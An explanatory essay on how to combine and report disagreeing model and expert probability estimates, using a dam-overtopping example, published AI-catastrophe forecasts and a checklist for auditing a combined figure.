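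Bradley applies the same idea to the capital formula, requiring the ruin limit to hold only under the models needed for the chosen level of confidence. Two markets with identical best estimates can therefore warrant different prices. If hurricane risk in Florida is better understood than earthquake risk in Pakistan, the range needed for earthquakes is wider and the minimum price is higher. An insurer that already has a lot of hurricane business might still prefer to insure the earthquakes, because doing so spreads its risks.

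The method has more trouble with the dam, whose models differ by a factor of 1,000 instead of 1.5. If the engineers trust Model B most and have no reliable order for the rest, Roussos and colleagues recommend taking B as the centre and adding the other models in order of their distance from it. In plain probabilities, C and D are both closer to B than A is, so A enters last. In orders of magnitude, A and C are equally close to B, so they enter together, before D. The worse end of the range is 1 in 1,000 until A enters and 1 in 100 afterwards, so the choice of scale could decide whether the dam passes. If the engineers can't defend any centre, Roussos and colleagues would use the widest range, which brings back the worst-case rule.

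Zanetti extends the approach to natural hazards and allows a confidence ranking to have several centres, so an analyst doesn't have to pick one model to build around. He also asks experts directly for their confidence in the final frequency, instead of multiplying weights along the branches of a logic tree. In arguing against exact weights, he draws on Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, who ask why people who struggle to give a precise probability for the event would find it easier to give a precise probability that each model is right. The difficulty is real, but with the confidence approach an analyst still faces it when choosing the centre, the order and the boundaries between levels.

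The table compares the rules for the dam.

| Rule | Figure for the dam | Limit of 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 in 360 | Passes |
| Aversion to model uncertainty, μ = 200, loss of 20% of income | 1 in 313 | Passes |
| Half the weight on the best model, half on the worst | just over 1 in 200 | Fails narrowly |
| Aversion to model uncertainty, μ = 200, loss of 99% of income | 1 in 118 | Fails |
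| 85th or 90th percentile | 1 in 100 | Fails |
| Worst model | 1 in 100 | Fails |
| Confidence approach with no defensible centre | 1 in 100 | Fails |

### Leaving the experts apart

Combining may be unnecessary. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), Granger Morgan, an engineer who works on public policy, advises against combining experts' distributions unless a policy requires a single one. The analyst can instead keep the distributions separate up to the decision, as with the models of the dam. For the Atlantic current, this would show that some scientists saw no danger and others saw near-certain collapse at 6°C, while an average of 45% would match the view of neither expert in the example. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk based partly on the same paper, Morgan adds that questioning experts is no cheap substitute for doing the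 science.

The practical objection is that an insurer has to quote one price, and a regulator with a fixed limit has to say yes or no. If the analyst hands over 12 separate answers, someone will combine them later, perhaps by eye and without recording how. Morgan's exception for policies that need a single figure therefore covers many of the cases where people ask for one. In those cases, the analyst can combine the results as the last step and publish the separate results alongside the combined figure.

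### A report for the dam

A report that does this for the dam needs one table and a few sentences.

| Model | Annual probability | Weight | Share of the average | Meets the limit of 1 in 200? | Average without this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100 | 25% | 90% | No | 1 in 2,700 |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | 25% | 9% | Yes | 1 in 297 |
| C | 1 in 10,000 | 25% | 0.9% | Yes | 1 in 272 |
| D | 1 in 100,000 | 25% | 0.09% | Yes | 1 in 270 |

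> The chance that the river overtops the dam in a given year is 1 in 360, the arithmetic average of four models' estimates. The estimates range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with a median of 1 in 1,800. The engineers weighted the models equally because they found no good reason to prefer any of them. The average meets the legal limit of 1 in 200, but Model A's estimate is twice the limit. The average would breach the limit if Model A's weight rose from 25% to above 48%, with the rest shared equally among the others. The models cover only the river. If jammed spillway gates would also cause an overtopping once in 1,000 years, the average rises to 1 in 265. A survey of old flood deposits could help confirm or rule out Model A. Anyone using these results for several dams, several years or a series of barriers should run the calculation separately with each model's estimate and then average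 the results.

The 48% figure is the one most likely to prevent an argument. Two experts who disagree about whether Model A deserves a weight of 20% or 35% don't need to settle it, because the dam passes the average test either way. The table also shows that the case for the dam's safety depends on doubting Model A, so a reviewer with only one day should spend it examining that model.

### A published forecast of catastrophe

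Published forecasts vary in how much disagreement they report. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) announced a dashboard that combines the forecasts of four AI models and covers catastrophes that kill at least 10% of the world's population. On September 10, 2026, the unweighted median of the four forecasts was a 0.47% chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by the end of 2030, a 6% chance by 2050 and a 12.3% chance by 2100.

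The institute reports the four forecasts separately, so a reader can check the combination. For 2050 they range from 1.5% to 7.5%. Their median is 6%, so the middle two add up to 12% and the mean of all four is 5.25%. Dropping the highest forecast lowers the mean to 4.5%, and dropping the lowest raises it to 6.5%. No single forecast dominates the way Model A does at the dam, and the choice between mean and median hardly matters.

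The agreement is less reassuring than it looks. OpenAI made two of the four models and Anthropic made the other two. According to the project's page, Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses what to search for and read. But models with similar training that search the same internet can easily share a mistake, and a narrow range wouldn't show it.

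In the same announcement, the institute compares these forecasts with those of its panel of human experts, whose median forecasts were 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. It gives no range for the experts. With a median of 2%, the panel's mean could in principle be anywhere from about 1%, if the lower half all said zero and the upper half all said 2%, to about 51%, if the lower half all said 2% and the upper half all said 100%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which describes this panel of 339 experts, reports that disagreement between experts makes up about half of all the variation in their forecasts. A reader with a limit in mind would need to know what share of the panel gave a forecast above it.

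Splitting a forecast by its main assumption shows some of what a median hides. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the same panel's forecasts under slow and under rapid AI progress.

| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are also medians, but they show that the pace of AI progress alone changes the median by a factor of 5 to 12. Someone who thinks rapid progress is likely can use the right-hand column instead of disputing the overall 2%. The columns still don't show how much the experts disagree within each scenario.

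Error bars can also mislead. In the institute's study of human-caused epidemics, the black lines around the experts' median of 0.3% show a 95% confidence interval for the median itself, which describes how much the median might change with a different sample of similar experts. The interval would shrink with more experts, even if they disagreed just as much. A reader who took it for the range of expert opinion would think the experts agree far more than they do.

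A short forecast can still include a range. After a worker at a Siberian laboratory died of plague, the forecasting group Sentinel put the chance of more than 1,000 plague deaths worldwide in the following 12 months at 0.7%, with a range of 0.1% to 2.0% (Alexander, 2026, *Top Forecasters On The Plague*). A group could also explain in a few more words whether the range covers all the forecasters' estimates or only most of them.

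### Checking someone else's combined figure

Most of these checks need only the models' separate figures and a calculator.

1. Find out what the analyst averaged: probabilities, odds, return periods, percentiles or parameters. If the report says only "average" or "consensus", ask for the separate figures.
2. Ask whether the estimates exclude one another. Rival models of one river do. Experts who have read one another's work don't, and a different average may suit them.
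3. Ask who set the weights and whether they had already seen the results. Look for several versions of one idea that each have a full share of the weight.
4. Drop each model in turn. If the figure changes by more than a factor of two or three, read the evidence for that model before anything else.
5. Compare every model with the limit, and add up the weight on those that breach it. If the report gives only the average, divide it by the limit to get the highest that weight could be.
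6. Check what any range measures. It might be the spread of the models, the uncertainty within one model, or the uncertainty in a median.
7. Look for causes that every model leaves out, and be suspicious of any figure far below one in a million that rests on a long argument.
8. Check whether a later calculation reused the figure across sites, years or barriers. If it did, trust only the expected number of disasters, and ask for the rest to be recalculated under each model.
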